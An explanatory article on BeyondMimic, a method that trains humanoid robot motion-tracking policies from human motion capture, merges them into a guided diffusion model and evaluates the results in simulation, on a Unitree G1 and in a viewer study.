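# How BeyondMimic combines learned humanoid motion skills to perform tasks it was not trained on

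## What BeyondMimic is and what it builds on

BeyondMimic is a method for teaching humanoid robots to move like people and for directing the learned movements toward new goals. Liao, Truong and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, *BeyondMimic*, released before peer review. *Science Robotics* published the reviewed article under the same title in 2026. In simulation, a robot learns to keep its balance while reproducing recordings of people walking, running, dancing, fighting and getting up from the floor. Further training combines these skills into one model. A user can then steer the model toward a goal, such as following a joystick command or reaching a point on the floor, while the robot is operating and without retraining it.

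The robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid roughly 1.3 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. It has two legs, two arms and an electric motor at each joint, and it cannot walk until someone supplies a controller.

### From a person walking to a robot walking

To get the G1 to copy a person who crosses a room, turns left and stops, an engineer first needs a record of the person's movement. Motion capture provides this record. Cameras or body-worn sensors track the person, and software converts their readings into a sequence of poses, many per second.

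The poses do not fit the robot, whose legs are shorter, whose joints bend through different ranges and whose weight is distributed differently. If the G1 copied the person's hip and knee angles, its feet might hover above the floor or slide along it. Retargeting converts the poses into a reference motion, a version of the walk adapted to the robot's proportions. IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* describes one recent method, OmniRetarget, which preserves the relationships between the body, nearby objects and the ground instead of matching the human pose exactly.

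A reference motion still contains only positions over time, not how hard the ankle must push or how the hips should respond when a foot lands a little early. A neural network called a policy determines these. It takes in what the robot senses (joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body) and outputs motor commands many times a second. The commands are usually target joint angles, and a simple feedback rule converts the difference between the target and actual angles into a turning force.

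The policy is learned through reinforcement learning rather than written by hand. At first it issues more or less random commands, and the robot falls over. At each instant the training program assigns a reward, a number that measures how closely the robot's body matches the reference motion. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make an action more likely if it led to more total reward than usual from a given situation, and less likely if it led to less. This takes an enormous number of attempts, so researchers train the policy in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage.

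The last step is sim-to-real transfer, in which the finished policy is loaded onto the physical G1. The policy often works less well there because real floors, motors and joints differ from the simulated ones. A standard remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies friction, mass and similar properties during training so that the policy learns to tolerate a range of them. According to *ASAP* (2025), a paper on agile humanoid skills, too much variation can produce overly conservative policies. This is a serious drawback for agile motions such as cartwheels.

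### The problem of reuse

Suppose all this works and the G1 crosses the room, turns left and stops. Someone then wants it to turn right, or to stop at the door.

A policy trained by imitation alone can't be directed to do a new task. It can recover from a shove, but it then goes back to following the recording. It will turn left at the same moment in the sequence even if a chair now stands there, because the chair is not among its inputs. Engineers can instead drop the recording and reward the task directly, for example by rewarding forward speed. This produces sturdy walking, but as Liao and colleagues point out, every task then needs its own carefully designed reward, the movement tends to look unnatural, and the approach does not scale to the range of skills a general-purpose robot would need. A policy rewarded for walking forward has to be retrained in simulation before it can do something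 else.

Both routes fix the robot's tasks at training time. People, by contrast, seem able to use skills such as walking, turning and running for tasks that nobody had in mind when they learned them. BeyondMimic tries to give a robot some of that freedom by doing the demanding training once and leaving the task open until the robot is in operation.

Liao and colleagues call a task unseen when the model received no reward, label or example for its goal. The model did train on movements that can serve the goal, so the claim is much more modest than the phrase may suggest. For example, walking to a new point on the floor is an unseen task for a model that has learned to walk. But there is no reason to expect steering alone to make a model climb a ladder if its training recordings contain nothing like climbing.

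### Imitation before BeyondMimic

*Evolution of humanoid locomotion control*, a survey by Gu, Shi and colleagues, divides the history of the field into three periods: controllers built on explicit physical models, then reinforcement learning in large-scale simulation, and now generative models. Koushil Sreenath is an author of the survey and one of the two senior authors of BeyondMimic, which may help explain why this history ends near his own work. Learning from human recordings belongs to the second period and came to robotics from computer animation.

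*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to animate simulated characters, rewarding them for resembling a motion clip. Reinforcement learning could already make a character run, but with flailing arms, odd gaits and implausible posture, because it is very hard to write a reward for moving naturally. The DeepMimic policy received the state of the body and a number between 0 and 1 that marked how far through the clip the character should be, and it issued new joint targets thirty times a second.

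Two details of the training were critical for acrobatic skills. Peng and colleagues started practice attempts at different points along the clip, so that a character learning a backflip could practise the landing before it mastered the take-off. They also ended an attempt once the character fell, which kept the training data from filling up with examples of it struggling on the ground. The method worked for a human figure, a simulated Atlas robot, a dinosaur and a dragon, and the survey *Imitation learning for legged robot locomotion* counts more than thirty skills.

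DeepMimic also partly addressed the problem of reuse. Peng and colleagues added a second reward for a task, such as walking in a chosen direction or throwing a ball at a target, and the policy learned to imitate the clip while performing the task. They also tried several ways of combining clips, including a policy whose skills a user could trigger and a chain of single-clip policies that switched only where the next policy was likely to succeed. But because the task reward was part of training, a new kind of task required a new reward and another training run. A user could change the walking direction after training only because direction was already an input to the policy. The characters were also simulated, so the policy had exact information about their state and didn't have to deal with motors overheating.

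By 2025 several groups had brought the approach to real humanoids, at first one short movement at a time. The ASAP team, from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, measured the gap between simulation and reality. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, they retargeted human movement from videos, trained a tracking policy in simulation, and found that the physical robot performed worse than the simulated one. They recorded the robot's movements, used the recordings to bring the simulation closer to reality, and then trained the policy further. One result was a G1 performing Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration.

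KungfuBot, another system from that year, learned martial-arts moves such as a side kick. *HuB* (2025) focused on balance. Its robot held one-legged poses such as the Swallow Balance and Bruce Lee's Kick, and recovered after the researchers kicked a football hard into it. A robot running OmniH2O, an earlier general-purpose controller, fell during the Swallow Balance.

These advances extended what a humanoid could do, but each depended on work specific to the movement. Liao and colleagues argue that ASAP's correction has to be learned separately for each motion and tends to fit only that short clip, and that KungfuBot and HuB rely on hand-crafted randomisation for single short motions. These criticisms call for some caution because the researchers were presenting an alternative, but one of them, Sreenath, also co-wrote HuB, according to ML Anthology.

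Other groups instead trained one policy to follow many movements. *Assisted exploration of difficult transitions in humanoid motion tracking* describes a general shift in the field from specialists that reproduce a single clip to generalists that cover large collections. In August 2025, Liao and colleagues judged that generalists on real humanoids still sacrificed performance to cover more movements, and that some lost much of the quality of the original motion. In their assessment, TWIST was good mainly at static movements, while GMT handled some dynamic ones but did not track the robot's path through the room.

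However well it tracks, a generalist tracker also needs a reference motion at every moment. For the robot to walk to a door, something has to produce a description of that walk, similar to a recording. BeyondMimic uses a diffusion model to supply suitable movement.

### What a diffusion model does

A diffusion model is a program that learns from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind. The technique is familiar from image generators, which learn from pictures. BeyondMimic's model learns from trajectories, which are short records of the robot's movements and the policy actions that produced them.

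The training program adds random noise to a real trajectory, perhaps a second or less of the G1 walking, and the network learns to predict the clean version. The amount of noise varies from a little to so much that the walk is unrecognizable. After training at every noise level, the network can start from pure noise. It makes a rough prediction of a clean trajectory, uses it to remove some of the noise, and repeats this with the improved version until a plausible piece of movement remains. The network also receives the robot's last few moments of movement, so the new piece continues from where the robot is.

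The randomness is useful because more than one movement can follow from the same stance. A person might turn left or right to avoid a chair, and a network trained to give one best answer could output the average of the two, which is walking straight into the chair. A diffusion model can produce either turn, depending on the noise it starts from, so something else can influence the choice.

Researchers had already used diffusion models for movement in two main ways, and Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid the weaknesses of both. In one, the model plans a motion and a separate policy tracks it, which fails when the plan contains something the policy never learned to track. In the other, the model outputs motor commands directly. This avoids the mismatch, but joint commands do not show where the robot will end up, so there is no straightforward way to compare them with a goal such as reaching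 the door. The August 2025 version of BeyondMimic predicts the commands and the resulting body movement together. This design comes from Diffuse-CLoC, a system for simulated characters that Xiaoyu Huang, Takara Truong, Sreenath and others had developed earlier in 2025.

### The whole pipeline, once through

BeyondMimic starts with recordings of human motion. In August 2025 the main source was LAFAN1, a motion-capture collection of forty recordings, each several minutes long, that Unitree had already retargeted to its robots. For the diffusion model, the team used walking movements from LAFAN1 and a second collection, AMASS. The November 2025 revision used more material, about two and a half hours of motion, according to the entry on Liao and colleagues in the research index Frontier.

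Next, tracking policies learn in simulation to reproduce the recordings. BeyondMimic trains separate policies for different recordings but uses the same rewards and settings for all of them, unlike the approaches described above, which either train one generalist for everything or tune the training for each clip. Because the rewards and settings stay the same, adding a movement takes computing time but very little human effort.

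BeyondMimic then uses the policies as teachers. It runs them in simulation, records the robot's movements and the policies' commands, and trains a single diffusion model on the data. Training one model to reproduce the behaviour of several others is called distillation. The teachers matter because a recording of human motion contains no motor commands. A policy that has learned to perform the recording can supply them, along with examples of how to recover from a disturbance.

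The final stage, guidance, happens while the robot is operating. The user writes a cost function, a formula that gives lower scores to better predicted trajectories. For the walk to the door, the cost could be the distance between the door and the robot's predicted position. Each time the diffusion model removes some noise, the software works out which small change to the trajectory would lower the cost and adjusts the trajectory that way. Meanwhile, the model pulls the trajectory toward the kind of motion found in the training data. If neither influence overwhelms the other, the robot walks to the door in a recognisably human way. It carries out the beginning of the prediction and then predicts again from its new position, so the user can move the goal or replace the cost function while the robot is walking.

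### Versions and authors

BeyondMimic exists in versions that differ enough to make an undated figure misleading.

| Version | Date | Diffusion model | Tasks named in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 11 August 2025, with minor updates on 12 and 13 August | Predicts body movement and motor commands | Waypoint navigation, joystick control, obstacle avoidance |
| Revised preprint | 13 November 2025 | Latent diffusion, which uses compressed codes for the commands | Motion inpainting (filling in movement around fixed poses), joystick control, obstacle avoidance |
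| *Science Robotics* article | 26 August 2026 | Latent diffusion | As in the revised preprint |

When Liao and colleagues changed the model in November, they also made larger claims about what their approach could do. In August, they had called the difficulty of moving between distinct skills a key limitation. In the November abstract, they promised "seamless task switching" and the combination of agile behaviours.

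The journal article's date, 26 August 2026, comes from Frontier's entry, which links to the article at *Science Robotics*. Press coverage from September is consistent with that date. 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on a Hackster.io article, appeared eighteen days later, on 13 September, which is a normal delay for a second-hand report.

Qiayuan Liao, Xiaoyu Huang and Sreenath at Berkeley developed BeyondMimic with Takara Truong, Guy Tevet and C. Karen Liu at Stanford. Liao, a doctoral student in Sreenath's Hybrid Robotics group, came to the project after an internship at Boston Dynamics on the electric Atlas robot. Liao, Truong and Huang contributed equally, and Sreenath and Liu shared the supervision. Yuman Gao, who was acknowledged in the August preprint for help with the experiments, became the seventh author in the November revision. Amazon lent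 the team a test facility, and the funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Robotics and AI Institute.

The team has also released code. The main repository, HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, covers only the training of tracking policies, and separate software runs them on the robot. An outside group can use the repository to train a G1 on any LAFAN1 recording without adjusting the settings, but would need more than this repository to reproduce the diffusion model and its guidance.

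## Training policies to imitate human motion, and checking them

Most of the recordings BeyondMimic's policies learn to perform come from LAFAN1, a collection of motion sequences that each run for about three minutes. Each sequence has a broad theme (walking, running, dancing, jumping, fighting, or falling and getting up) but mixes many movements. One of the dances, for example, includes a cartwheel. Other researchers now use the collection as a benchmark. *∇Mimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid policies more efficiently, reports scores on all forty sequences.

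Long recordings are hard for a robot to imitate because it has to get through every difficult moment to reach the end. A three-minute recording might contain twenty such moments. If the robot has a 99% chance of getting through each one, it will finish about 82% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it will finish about 12% of the time.

Liao and colleagues nevertheless use the same settings for every recording. They think the approach works mainly because they carefully chose what the policy should match, what it senses, how its output reaches the motors, and which simulator properties to vary.

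### Matching a recording after the robot has drifted

The reference motion gives the position, orientation and velocity of every part of the robot's body in room coordinates. Matching all of them is hard because a robot that gets pushed, or whose feet slip a little, soon ends up away from its position in the recording.

If the G1 has drifted 40 cm to the right of its recorded position halfway through a dance, its hands, feet, knees and head will all be 40 cm from their recorded positions, even if its pose is correct. A policy that tried to match those absolute positions would have to lurch sideways, which would spoil the dance and might make the robot fall.

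Liao and colleagues avoid this by choosing one part of the body, usually the pelvis or the torso, as an anchor. The anchor keeps its recorded target. For every other part, the software moves the recording to the robot. It slides the recorded pose across the floor until the recorded anchor is over the same spot as the real one, and turns the pose about the vertical axis until both face the same way. Heights and tilts still come from the recording. The target position of a body part is then

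target = a + Q(x − c)

where x is the recorded position of the part and c is the recorded position of the anchor. Q is the rotation that turns the recorded heading to the robot's heading, and a combines the robot's horizontal position with the recorded height of the anchor. If the recorded left hand is 30 cm to the left of the torso and one metre above the floor, the target is 30 cm to the left of the robot's own torso and one metre up, wherever the robot happens to stand.

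This division makes physical sense because moving a pose across a level floor or turning it to face another direction doesn't affect its balance, but tilting or lowering it does.

The policy can still correct the 40 cm offset because it receives the anchor's error as an input. Liao and colleagues also describe an optional reward for bringing the anchor back to its recorded place. The target velocities stay as recorded, in room coordinates, so a robot that has turned too far still gets some reward for travelling in the original direction. Many body parts sit close together, so the training program scores only a selection of them to reduce computation.

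*Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much drift this formulation tolerates, using BeyondMimic to train policies on 21 clips from LAFAN1. C. Karen Liu, one of BeyondMimic's two senior authors, was part of the Stanford team behind the study. In simulation, using reference motions that Unitree had retargeted, the robot's body parts were on average 77 mm from their recorded positions in the room, but 23 mm off when measured relative to the robot's root. The robot therefore kept the shape of the movement about three times as accurately as its place on the floor.

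### What the policy receives

At each step the policy receives a list of numbers describing the present moment. On a G1 with 29 joints the list has 160 entries:

| Input | Entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded joint angles and speeds | 58 | Tell the policy where it is in the motion |
| Position and orientation error of the anchor | 9 | Reveal drift and tilt |
| Velocity and rotation rate of the robot's root | 6 | Describe how the whole body is moving |
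| Measured joint angles and speeds | 58 | Describe the robot's pose |
| The policy's previous action | 29 | Shows what it last commanded |

The policy uses the recorded joint angles only to track its place in the motion, replacing the clock used in DeepMimic. Training rewards the policy for matching the recorded positions and movements of body parts, not the joint angles, so it can bend a knee more than the recording does if this keeps the feet and torso where they should be.

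The orientation error, which is the difference between the torso's recorded and actual orientation, also helps with balance. The recording includes which way is up at every moment, so the policy can use the error to infer how far the robot is leaning. Liao and colleagues encode this error as six numbers, the first two columns of a rotation matrix, and use three more for position.

A real robot can't always estimate its position and linear velocity reliably, particularly while getting up from the floor. In that case, engineers can remove the three entries for position error and the three for linear velocity from the policy's input, leaving 154. The policy then gets no information about whether the robot has drifted from its intended position.

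The list contains no history apart from the last action, which is a debatable choice. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained a series of policies for the G1, changing one design choice at a time, and tested them in simulation on 1,024 motions held out of training. Their standard policy received the last ten steps of measurements and commands. Removing this history raised the errors at the robot's base by 38% to 50% and those of its limbs by about 10%.

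Their policies had a harder job because each had to follow thousands of different motions without a direct measure of how far the robot had drifted. A BeyondMimic policy that learns one recording may need memory less. The same researchers also found that removing the recorded joint speeds and keeping only the angles increased most errors by roughly 7% to 15%, which supports Liao and colleagues' design.

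Training also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the present situation. The learning algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic receives the same inputs as the policy, plus the pose of each body part relative to the anchor, which the simulator can supply exactly. A real G1 couldn't measure all of this, but it doesn't need to, because only the policy runs on the robot.

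### Soft joints

The policy's output reaches each motor through a feedback rule that behaves like a spring and a damper:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

An engineer has to choose the stiffness and damping before training. Many groups set them by hand. Liao and colleagues calculate them from the motor's reflected inertia, which is the resistance to acceleration that the spinning rotor adds at the joint. A gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.000025 kg m² behind a 20:1 gearbox, for instance, contributes 0.01 kg m² at the joint. The rules are

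stiffness = inertia × (natural frequency)²

damping = 2 × damping ratio × inertia × natural frequency

The natural frequency is how fast the joint would oscillate on its spring without damping. Liao and colleagues set it to 10 Hz, or about 62.8 radians per second. With the illustrative inertia of 0.01 kg m² and their damping ratio of 2, this gives a stiffness of about 39.5 N m per radian and a damping of about 2.5 N m s per radian.

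A damping ratio of 1 would bring an ideal joint to its target as fast as possible without overshoot, so a ratio of 2 looks sluggish. BeyondMimic uses the higher value because the calculation includes only the motor's inertia, not that of the attached limb. If the true inertia were four times the calculated one, the joint's actual natural frequency would be 5 Hz and its damping ratio would be 1.

The policy does not output target angles directly. It outputs a number for each joint, which the software scales and adds to a fixed standing pose:

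target angle = standing angle + scale × action

scale = 0.25 × maximum torque ÷ stiffness

For a joint with a limit of 50 N m, the scale is 0.25 × 50 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.32 radians (18 degrees). If the joint is at rest at its standing angle, an action of 1 produces 12.5 N m, a quarter of the maximum. An action of 1 produces the same fraction at every joint, so the network doesn't have to learn that an output that is small for the knee is large for the wrist.

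With springs this soft, the joint rarely reaches its target angle. A knee supporting a load of 30 N m needs a target about 0.76 radians, or 44 degrees, beyond its actual angle. Liao and colleagues use the targets to command torque, and let the targets exceed the joint's mechanical range. If the software capped targets at the limit of that range, a deeply bent knee could not push at full strength toward the limit.

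Animators of simulated characters often do the opposite and make the joints very stiff, so that the limbs move almost exactly to the positions the policy commands. This is practical in a simulator with perfect measurements, but it causes trouble on hardware. An error of 0.01 radians in a joint reading produces an unwanted torque of 0.4 N m at a stiffness of 39.5 N m/rad, and 4 N m at ten times that stiffness, and the motor has to follow this noise many times a second. If the floor forces an ankle 0.1 radians away from its target when the robot lands from a jump, the soft joint resists with about 4 N m and gives way, while the stiff one resists with about 40 N m and sends the shock up the leg.

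Amadio and Mingo Hoffman have since tested soft against stiff joints, a comparison Liao and colleagues did not publish in August 2025. They used BeyondMimic's rules as their standard and compared them with the stiffer, hand-picked values common in other systems. Neither was clearly more accurate in simulation, where the stiffer joints reduced the orientation error of the limbs by 7% but increased that of the base by 8%. On the physical G1, stiffer joints raised the peak torque from 54.5 to 75.2 N m and made the ankles oscillate more, though the average torque barely changed. Soft joints seem to reduce peak strain on the hardware with little loss of accuracy.

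### Rewards, penalties and early endings

At each step the training program calculates four errors: in position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. Each error is the squared distance from the target, averaged over the selected body parts. An exponential then turns it into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = exp(−mean squared error ÷ σ²)

The constant σ sets how large an error counts as serious. Liao and colleagues chose a value for each of the four errors by experiment. *MimicAll* (2026), a later tracking system for several kinds of humanoid, uses a scale of 0.3 for position. With that scale, assuming it is in metres, the position reward is 0.89 when every body part is 10 cm from its target, 0.37 at 30 cm, and 0.02 at 60 cm.

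The four rewards have equal weight and add up to at most 4. Equal weights leave fewer numbers to adjust than earlier designs, which often balanced many terms against each other for each motion. However, averaging over body parts means that a single badly placed limb lowers the position reward only slightly. If one hand is 30 cm off and the other nine selected parts are perfect, the position reward is still 0.90.

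Liao and colleagues subtract only three penalties from the reward. The first applies when a joint nears the end of its range. The second discourages abrupt changes between consecutive actions, which would make a real robot jitter. The third depends on how many body parts, excluding the end effectors (normally the hands and feet), press too hard against another part of the robot. They kept the list short because penalties can interfere with imitation, as a penalty on effort would by lowering the reward for every jump.

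An attempt ends early when the robot has clearly stopped following the recorded motion. This happens if the anchor's height, its forward or sideways tilt, or the height of a hand or foot differs too much from the recording. Checking the hands and feet catches some misplaced limbs that the averaged reward penalizes too little.

These limits are relative to the recording because the collection includes falling down and getting up, which would be impossible to learn if an attempt ended whenever the torso came near the floor. The limits also ignore horizontal position and heading, so drifting two metres across the room while dancing correctly does not count as a failure.

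### What the simulator varies

Liao and colleagues randomise three properties of the simulated world:

- The friction of the ground, since a gym floor and a polished one differ.
- The zero positions of the joints. If a sensor on the real robot is misaligned by a degree, every reading and every command for that joint is off by a degree, and the simulator reproduces this by shifting both together.
- The position of the torso's centre of mass, which depends on things like the battery and cabling.

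BeyondMimic also disturbs the robot at random during training so that it practises recovering, but keeps the list of variations short to avoid overly cautious policies. According to the Frontier entry on Liao and colleagues, the later version uses the manufacturer's figures for the robot without system identification, which means measuring a particular robot and correcting the simulator to match it. BeyondMimic therefore makes no correction like ASAP's, and its hardware results are the main evidence that a reasonable model of the robot and a few well-chosen variations can be enough.

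### Practising the difficult seconds

If the program spreads the starting points of its training attempts evenly over a three-minute recording, only about one attempt in 180 starts during a one-second cartwheel. The policy then gets a lot of practice at walking, which it mastered early on, and very little at the cartwheel, which still makes it fall.

BeyondMimic's solution is adaptive sampling. The training program divides the recording into one-second bins and keeps a running failure rate for each. It updates these rates gradually so that a few unlucky falls do not redirect the training. It then starts more attempts in the bins where failures are common, and also shortly before them, because a cartwheel that collapses in the middle has often gone wrong at the take-off.

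Liao and colleagues' printed formula changes symbols partway through, but the method is simple to state with one set. Let fᵢ be the failure rate of bin i, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1. If the program looks at the bin itself and the two that follow, the score of bin i is

sᵢ = fᵢ + γ fᵢ₊₁ + γ² fᵢ₊₂

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability pᵢ. The program then mixes in a small share λ of evenly spread starts. With n bins, the final probability of starting in bin i is

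qᵢ = λ ÷ n + (1 − λ) pᵢ

In a five-second example recording, the robot runs up for three seconds, turns a cartwheel in the fourth and stands still in the fifth. The example assumes that the robot fails only in the cartwheel bin, at a rate of 0.8, and that γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1.

| Bin | Movement | Failure rate | Score | Share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run-up | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | Run-up | 0 | 0.2 | 15% |
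| 3 | Run-up | 0 | 0.4 | 28% |
| 4 | Cartwheel | 0.8 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 5 | Standing | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Uniform sampling would start 20% of attempts in each bin. Here, more than half the attempts start at the cartwheel, and most of the others start in the two seconds before it. The remaining bins get 2% each, which comes from λ and keeps the policy from losing its ability to stand. As the policy gets better at the cartwheel, the failure rate there falls and more attempts start at whatever is now hardest.

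To test the method, Liao and colleagues trained policies with and without it on five motions. They counted how many training iterations (rounds of collecting simulated attempts and updating the network) each policy needed before it could complete the whole motion in the MuJoCo simulator. BeyondMimic trains policies in a different simulator, so this test also guards against policies that exploit quirks of the training simulator.

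| Motion | Without adaptive sampling | With adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Swallow Balance (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| Dance sequence with a cartwheel | Failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Dance sequence with jumping spins | Failed at the spins | 9,000 |
| Fighting and sports sequence | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

The three policies that failed had still not succeeded after 30,000 iterations. Each got stuck at one identifiable hard movement, which is encouraging because adaptive sampling was designed to solve this problem. Liao and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each training run, and reinforcement learning can vary a good deal from run to run, so the savings on the two short clips are uncertain. Luck is much less likely to explain three failures against three successes.

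The experiment compares adaptive sampling only with even sampling, so another way of focusing on hard passages might work as well. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also replay poorly tracked clips and passages more often, but they did not test the effect of this on its own.

### Completing the recordings in simulation

For the August 2025 preprint, Liao and colleagues chose 25 LAFAN1 sequences at random, with at least one from each category, and reported that their policies could complete all of them in simulation. (Their results table lists 28 sequences, all completed, which suggests that the number in the text was out of date.) This strongly supports using one set of training settings for every motion, because settings that suited only some kinds of motion should have failed on parts of a random selection that included dances, sprints, fights and falls.

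"Completed" is a loose standard, though, because it doesn't show how often a policy would succeed over repeated attempts with slightly different noise. Araújo and colleagues measured success rates on 21 clips lasting from 5 seconds to a little over 2 minutes, most of which match the length of a clip that Liao and colleagues ran on the physical robot. For each clip, they trained a BeyondMimic policy and tested it 100 times in the training simulator, 4,096 times with randomised physics, and 100 times in MuJoCo with the software that runs the real robot. The MuJoCo test included noisy state estimation and the timing irregularities of the real control system.

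With Unitree's references, every policy succeeded in at least 99% of trials in each of the main tests. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the end without its anchor's height or orientation straying too far from the recording. These results are impressive for one set of training settings, but the clips excluded crawling and getting up from the floor, where contact with the ground is most complicated.

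Araújo and colleagues also found that this reliability depends heavily on the first frame of a clip, because the robot starts from a standard pose and has to get into the recorded motion from there. One policy for a turning motion succeeded in 47% of MuJoCo trials when it began at the start of the clip, and in 100% when it began 49 frames later. The main results for that clip use the later start.

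The quality of the retargeting also matters. Araújo and colleagues trained BeyondMimic on the same human movements after converting them with three publicly available methods. One method made the body sink into the ground in two long dances, by 60 cm in one case, and the policies completed neither dance in MuJoCo. Another made the robot's legs pass through each other during a run with sudden stops, and the success rate was 26%. The team's own method, GMR, produced sudden jumps in the waist angle during one dance, and the success rate was 51%. Most other motions worked with any of the methods.

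"No tuning for each motion" describes the training, and it assumes that someone has prepared clean references. Unitree had already done this for LAFAN1 with an unpublished method. Movements taken from ordinary video are harder to prepare. *MimicX* (2026) refines such references according to how well a policy can follow them. In matched tests, a version of the BeyondMimic recipe completed ten of twelve motions, and MimicX completed eleven. A difference of one motion is weak evidence about which system is better, but the result shows that the recipe can fail when the reference is less carefully prepared.

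### On the physical robot

Liao and colleagues then selected 29 clips for the real G1, including short motions from earlier projects. The LAFAN1 clips came from 14 of the sequences. The shortest lasted about 5 seconds, and the longest was a complete dance. Together the clips total roughly 15 minutes, out of well over an hour of motion that the policies had completed in simulation. The robot ran the policies on its own computer, without external cameras to track it.

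The robot performed Ronaldo's celebration and KungfuBot's side kick, and repeated them five times in a row without visible loss of quality. It also held HuB's one-legged poses, though it occasionally had to recover its balance. From the long sequences, it hopped on one leg and on two, did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted out and back, and jumped forward with half and full turns. According to Liao and colleagues, no earlier research had shown a humanoid doing these movements, except possibly Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Other clips, including the Charleston, the moonwalk, an elderly person's walk, badminton and tennis, tested whether the robot preserved the style of a movement.

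In the November 2025 revision, Liao and colleagues add spin-kicks, flip-kicks and aerial cartwheels, in which the hands do not touch the floor, again with shared settings. According to Frontier's entry, the team ran 30 clips on the robot, and it tends to stumble at the beginning and end of motions. This is roughly what one would expect from Araújo and colleagues' results with different starting frames.

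The demonstrations cover a remarkable range of movements. A single successful double cartwheel is enough to prove that the hardware and the policy are capable of one, but it is harder to judge how dependable the robot is. For the August paper, the team selected clips because their test area was small, and favoured dynamic movements with a lot of ground contact. This makes it unlikely that they picked the easy parts, but they do not say whether they tried other clips and left them out after failures. For example, none of the three sequences in the "fight" category contributed a clip to the hardware tests. 商傳媒 calls the 30 later motions representative, without explaining how the team chose them.

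The August paper also gives no success rate for any clip on the robot. The only count it reports is five repetitions of the short dynamic motions, and a policy that succeeds 70% of the time would still manage five in a row about once in every six tries. It reports no count for the cartwheels and spins, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge occasional failures when the robot misjudges its own position, for instance while getting up. The simulated trials make a high success rate plausible for the movements they cover, but they don't show how the robot would perform over a hundred attempts on a real floor as its motors heat up and wear.

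### The viewer study

A robot can stay upright through a dance without moving like a person. Body-position errors in millimetres can't establish whether its motion looks human, because a small tremor can look wrong while a larger, smoother error goes unnoticed. For the later version, Liao and colleagues therefore asked people to judge this.

Seventy-seven viewers compared the G1 walking and running under BeyondMimic and under Unitree's built-in controller. According to Frontier's entry, they judged BeyondMimic more human-like and natural 70.8% of the time overall. If viewers had to choose one of two clips, guessing would give 50%, so this is a clear preference.

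At least some of the 77 people must have made more than one comparison, because one answer each could produce 70.1% or 71.4%, but not 70.8%. Neither Frontier nor 商傳媒 reports how many comparisons each person made, whether the clips appeared in random order, whether the two robots moved at the same speed, or whether viewers could answer that they saw no difference. Such details can shift the result by several points. For example, a faster robot may look more athletic and win votes for a reason that has little to do with style.

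Araújo and colleagues describe their evaluation more fully in their study of retargeting. They showed 20 people five-second clips in random order and without labels, and asked each person 45 questions about which version was closer to the original human movement. Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell.

The choice of baseline limits what the result shows more than these gaps do. Unitree's controller makes the robot walk and run on command, and there is no sign that it was meant to reproduce a particular person's movement, so a policy trained on human recordings ought to look more human. The comparison also leaves out the kicks, spins and dances for which BeyondMimic is best known. To find out whether BeyondMimic's method produces better-looking motion than other imitation methods, viewers would have to compare it with one of them, such as GMT or ASAP, performing the same motion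 on the same robot.

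## Merging many policies into one diffusion model

After the first stage of training, BeyondMimic has a separate policy for every recording. If the G1 is walking under one policy and the user wants it to turn left, another recording may contain a suitable turn. To use it, the software would have to find a moment in that recording when the body was moving much as the robot is now, then switch to that recording's policy mid-stride.

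Liao and colleagues instead train a single diffusion model on data from all the policies. When several recordings include nearly the same stance, the model can continue from it with the motion that followed in any of them.

Truong, Piseno and colleagues (2024) argue in *PDP* that reinforcement learning struggles to master a large set of tasks with one policy, while specialists are fairly easy to train. This is a reason to train specialists first instead of training one policy on every recording from the start. Once the specialists exist, the rest is supervised learning, which means fitting a network to stored examples of correct answers. Takara Truong and C. Karen Liu later used this approach in BeyondMimic.

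BeyondMimic's merged model predicts both states and actions, which is its main design choice. A state describes where the body is and how it is moving, and an action is the command a policy sends to the joints. Earlier systems predicted states, actions or both, and their results explain this choice.

### A planner with a separate tracker

A model that predicts only states is a motion planner, and it needs a tracking policy to carry out its plans. *CLoSD* (Tevet, Raab and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for a simulated character. Its planner, a diffusion model, receives a written instruction, such as striking a target with a high kick, and a target location for one joint. It generates two seconds of movement, which a general-purpose tracker then performs. The planner starts its next plan from the last second of the character's actual movement. Guy Tevet later joined the BeyondMimic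 team.

The weakness of this design is the gap between plan and control. The planner learns what movement looks like, without any physics, so a plan may contain a sliding foot or a body that floats slightly above the floor. The tracker learned from recordings of real people and may not cope with such a plan. Tevet and colleagues therefore trained the tracker further on the planner's output. They measured success over 1,000 attempts per task:

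| Version of CLoSD | Reach a point | Strike a bag | Sit on a sofa | Get up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 90% | 88% | 98% |
| Tracker without the extra training | 100% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Whole plan generated in advance | 100% | 80% | 19% | 23% |

The extra training clearly helped, but it weakens the case for a planner that can take on new tasks at run time, since the tracker first had to be trained with the sofa and the bag. The results also don't isolate the effect of flawed plans, because the original tracker had never been trained with objects, which could explain much of its trouble with the sofa. The gap didn't hurt performance when the character only had to reach a point.

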